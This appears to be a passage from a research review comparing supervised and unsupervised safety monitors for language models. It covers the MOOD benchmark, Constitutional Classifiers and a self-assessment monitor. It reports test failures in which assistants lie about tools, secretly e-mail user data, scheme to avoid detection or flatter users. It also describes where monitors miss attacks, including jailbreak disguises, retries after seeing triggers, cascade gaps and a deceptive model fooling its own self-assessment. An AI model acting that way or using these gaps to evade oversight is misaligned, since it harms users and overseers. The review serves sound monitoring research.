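| Vicuna | 0.912 / 0.889 | 0.369 / 0.188 | 0.554 / 0.403 |

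MTK had a higher AUROC than the probe on three of the four models and caught more attacks on the same three at the 5% target. At the 1% target, the probe caught more attacks on three models, including more than twice as many on Llama-2 and Llama-3. So which detector used the labels better depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

MTK's lead on Vicuna at the 1% target is partly due to a less strict threshold. Its realized FPR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the probe, though these rates are imprecise because they correspond to ten and six false alarms among 500 prompts. The averages are also sensitive to small families, since the three versions of PAP have only 19, 37 and 44 prompts but each counts as much as a family with 500. MTK's results also come from default seeds that were favourable to it, and the study reports no similar advantage for the probe's seed.

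Supervised performance depends on what the probe was trained on, so it is not a fixed ceiling for unsupervised detectors. Chen and colleagues' supervised probe caught 80% to 95% of unsafe responses at a 5% FPR on familiar safe data, but it was trained on the same benchmarks it was tested on. The probe in Tehabsim and colleagues' test was trained only on undisguised harmful requests, and it caught 40% to 71% of the jailbreaks at the same target FPR. An unsupervised detector could match that probe and still miss half of the attacks. A probe trained on examples from all twelve families would give a better estimate of the ceiling, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not include one.

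The drop on new attacks is much larger in network security. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four supervised classifiers on records of ordinary network traffic and six families of attack. At a 1% FPR, they caught nearly every new example from those families. Zaro then left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifiers on it. On average, a random forest caught 76.2% of the attacks from the missing family, XGBoost caught 40.2%, and two neural networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%.

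Supervised classifiers are weak on new attacks, but detectors fitted only to normal data don't necessarily do better. Zaro also tested an isolation forest trained on ordinary traffic alone. Its mean AUROC was 0.88, but it caught only 10.5% of attacks on average at the same target, because much harmless traffic was more unusual than the attacks. Port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open connections, were the exception. The isolation forest caught 61% of them, while the random forest caught 48% and the other classifiers at most 10% when trained without port scans.

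## Monitors tested on harms their training did not cover

Supervised monitors can also miss most new kinds of harm when the language model itself misbehaves, rather than a user attacking it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier that caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had learned from, but an average of 31% across seven other kinds. Combining it with two anomaly scores raised that average to 39%.

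### How MOOD keeps the test failures new

Developers train guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a harm that is new to an existing model. Feng and colleagues therefore restricted the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), supplies 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and a large set of general instructions. A monitor may use only this data and a language model pretrained to predict text, with no safety training.

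To produce the labelled conversations, a language model answered prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of requests to an AI assistant, with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model then judged how harmful each answer was.

Four of the seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks
- conversations in which the assistant lies about a tool that failed or does not exist
- conversations in which it secretly uses a tool, for example to e-mail the user's data to somebody
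- programming requests that it answers with insecure code

The other three pair familiar prompts with new kinds of response. The assistant either schemes (reasoning about a hidden harmful goal and how to avoid detection), flatters the user extravagantly, or steers the user into harmful behaviour, which Feng and colleagues call "controlling".

Another language model checked samples of the training data for each type of failure. It found matches in at most 4% of conversations for six of the types, but in 7.8% of the labelled conversations for the "controlling" type. The paper attributes most of the matches to errors by the checking model. But 7.8% of the labelled set is about 6,600 conversations, so if a quarter of the matches were real, the classifier's training data contained more than 1,600 examples of a failure it was supposed to exclude.

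Each monitor's threshold was the score that 1% (about 22) of 2,160 safe test conversations from the same source as the training data exceeded. These conversations were also used to measure the false positive rate, so the measured rate on familiar safe text is 1% by construction.

### Adding an anomaly score to a classifier

Feng and colleagues tried two anomaly scores that learn only from the safe training conversations. One is perplexity, which is high if a language model trained on those conversations finds the new text hard to predict. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's own activations at the last token. They added these scores to the classifier's output:

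S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the classifier's outputs were much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 8. A known harm with an output of 4 and a distance of 60 scores 10, and a new failure with an output of 0 and a distance of 95 scores 9.5, so the monitor flags both. An ordinary safe conversation with an output of −3 and a distance of 60 scores 3 and passes. But a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language, with an output of −3 and a distance of 120, scores 9 and causes a false alarm.

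They chose λ using 784 labelled conversations with known harms and no examples of the new failures. They took the largest value that did not lower recall on these conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the percentage of failures caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harms | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
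| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Secret tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages, which rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, overstate how well the classifier detects new failures because they include the known harms. Excluding "controlling", which may not have been new, the classifier's average falls to 23%. It did much worse on unfamiliar prompts (12% on average) than on familiar prompts with new responses (57%).

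Two other approaches were less successful. Taking the highest score from five separately trained classifiers caught slightly fewer new failures than one classifier did, because the five usually made the same mistakes. Feng and colleagues prompted six models with general instruction training, but no specialised safety training, to rate how well each conversation followed a written set of principles. Five of the six caught nothing at the 1% threshold. The researchers explain that the models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced an extremely strict threshold.

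### How much the anomaly scores helped

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks and barely at all with tool use and insecure code. Perplexity did little for tool use because only a few tokens were surprising, which barely raises the average. If five tokens in a 200-token conversation have a perplexity of 50 and the rest have 10, the average is 11. If flattering language instead raises half of the tokens to 20, the average is 15.

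Feng and colleagues write that the Mahalanobis distance helped most on the failures whose activations lay furthest from the line along which known safe and unsafe conversations fell. They measured improvement relative to the classifier's recall, so a rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code in their 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model counted as infinite. On the same model, recall rose by 22 percentage points on jailbreaks and by at most 3.2 on insecure code and the two kinds of tool failure.

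An operator could also get about the same overall gain by tolerating more false alarms. With known harms included, the classifier alone averaged 44.1% at a 2% FPR, while the version with both anomaly scores averaged 45.7% at a 1% FPR. The benefit of the Mahalanobis distance grew with the FPR, from about one percentage point at 0.5% to 12 at 2%. The appendix and the main results differ by one or two points at a 1% FPR, so small differences between the combinations mean little.

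Feng and colleagues report that adding anomaly scores helped more than making the classifier 20 times larger. This was true of the Qwen2.5 models, where a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with both scores caught 30% of new failures on average and a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone caught 28%. It was not true of the Gemma models, where the smallest classifier (2 billion parameters) caught 27% with both scores and the largest (27 billion) caught 33% without them.

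### Twenty harmless examples in Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to test for false alarms. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance, 98.4%. But the same Mahalanobis monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance reduced the FPR on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have such a large effect because the original data hardly vary in the direction that distinguishes Swahili. If m added examples all lie at a distance D in one direction from the mean of n safe examples, the new distance in that direction is approximately

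D′ = D / √(1 + mD²/n)

With D = 100, n = 50,000 and m = 20, the distance falls to 45. This is one of the strongest results for a small labelled sample, though the labels marked harmless text and changed the score instead of the threshold. They would probably not prevent false alarms on another unfamiliar language, which Feng and colleagues did not test. The changed score would also make any new attack written in Swahili look less unusual.

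The benchmark has no harmless counterparts for the other unfamiliar prompts, such as innocent questions in code or ordinary programming help. Some of the 70% recall on jailbreaks may therefore come from recognising odd formatting.

### Training on more kinds of harm

Labels for other failures helped more than the anomaly scores did. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on the original data plus six of the seven new failure types, then tested each on the type left out. For Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 52%, compared with 39% for the original classifier with both anomaly scores. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code reached only 2%. This training required thousands of additional labelled failures.

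They were cautious about this result because some of the new types resemble each other, such as the two involving tools. To separate the effect of similarity from that of diversity, they also trained six classifiers, each with one extra type, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The average catch rate was 47%. The single classifier trained on all six types was clearly better on scheming and secret tool use but not on most of the others, so they concluded that varied training data alone can't be relied on.

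The comparison somewhat understates the value of varied data. Each of the six classifiers may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so their combined FPR can reach 6%, while the single classifier is limited to 1%. However, the safe test conversations all began with HH-RLHF prompts, which do not involve tools. A classifier that learned to treat all tool use as suspicious would have caught more failures without flagging more of these safe conversations.

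### How far behind an unsupervised detector would be

Feng and colleagues did not test perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance on its own, so their results don't include a purely unsupervised detector. The classifier caught 91% of known harms but only 31% of new ones, so an unsupervised detector that caught 40% of every kind of failure at the same FPR would trail it by 51 percentage points on known harms and lead it by nine on new ones. On insecure code, the classifier caught a smaller share of failures than flagging 1% of conversations at random would have.

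Zaro's network-security tests compared both kinds of detector on the same data. At a 1% target, the isolation forest was roughly 90 percentage points behind the supervised classifiers on attack families those classifiers had trained on. When a family was missing from their training data, the gap shrank to between 12 and 66 points, depending on the classifier, but only because the supervised classifiers did worse.

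Published results for language models fit this pattern less well. When tested on the benchmarks it had learned from, the ETH Zürich probe caught 22 to 45 percentage points more unsafe responses than the best unsupervised detector on the five larger models. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, every jailbreak family was new to the probe, but it still beat windowed perplexity by at least 15 points. Windowed perplexity was the only detector in those tests that used no harmful examples, so a better unsupervised detector might have come closer.

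A score on known harms is the right standard for an operator who expects the same kinds of harm to recur. If the monitor is meant to catch harms that nobody has labelled, it should be compared with a supervised classifier that was not trained on those harms either.

### A held-out test with familiar questions

Test designers can hold out one aspect of an attack while leaving others unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from obtaining information about chemical weapons and similar dangers. A language model writes training examples based on a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

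For one test, they set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from this last step. They report that the system blocked over 95% of these attempts with the filters, up from 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The main novelty in this test was how attackers disguised their requests. All the attempts aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the constitution covers explicitly. Sharma and colleagues describe only some of the attempts as entirely novel. The training data also included attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, so it may have contained some of the held-out techniques.

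They also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms, so the test was not entirely separate from calibration. This can't have inflated the result much, because there were only two thresholds to set and thousands of attempts. The result is good evidence that the filters recognise familiar dangers disguised in new ways, which is what they were built for. It does not show how they would handle a danger missing from the constitution.

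In a less predictable test of an earlier version of the filters, about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The improved version was not tested this way.

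Human attackers also tested a later design. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, the company added a first classifier that needs less of it and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first stage can raise more false alarms because they lead only to a second check. If it flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second stage flags 2% of those, the overall FPR is 0.1%. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Human attackers can invent disguises that no test designer has listed, but they too usually work towards harms that the developer has specified.

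### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic describes a monitor that it already uses on real traffic. After each of Claude's responses, the monitor adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. Because Claude has just processed the conversation, it can reuse most of that computation.

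At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

This monitor still depends on labels, though people do not have to write them one by one. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, reports that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correctly identifying violations and their categories, and for assigning priorities close to those of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview does not recognise some kind of harm, Claude may not either. Anthropic also needs conversations labelled harmless to set a threshold for a given false positive rate.

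According to 凤凰网, removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from this training hardly reduced recall on those harms, and recall on fraud stayed above 80%. This contrasts sharply with MOOD, but the harms were probably not new to Claude in the same sense. Feng and colleagues started from models without safety training because a finished model has already learned about many harms. Claude had presumably learned what fraud is, and that it should not assist with it, long before it learned to write assessments.

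Model size may also affect how many harms a monitor catches. In another test that 凤凰网 describes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. In MOOD, larger classifiers generally caught more new failures, but none of the six caught any insecure code without an anomaly score. Self-assessment is mainly meant to catch misuse by users, whereas the failures in MOOD are the assistant's own. A model that deceives its user could also be deceptive in its self-assessment.

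Self-assessment works better as a background monitor than as a filter. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block attacks in real time reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered it and try again. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation each night and sends suspicious accounts to its safety team. Zhang and colleagues write that this system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

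The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not the share of harmful conversations caught. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the reference classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. A monitor that flags 78% of those 1,000 flagged conversations could catch as few as 580 harmful ones, if it flags all 200 of the reference classifier's mistakes. It could also catch as many as 980, if it flags none of those mistakes and finds the 200 harmful conversations that the reference classifier missed. The test would count those 200 as false alarms. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, people would have to review conversations that the reference classifier passed, and in this example they would read about 500 for each harmful one.
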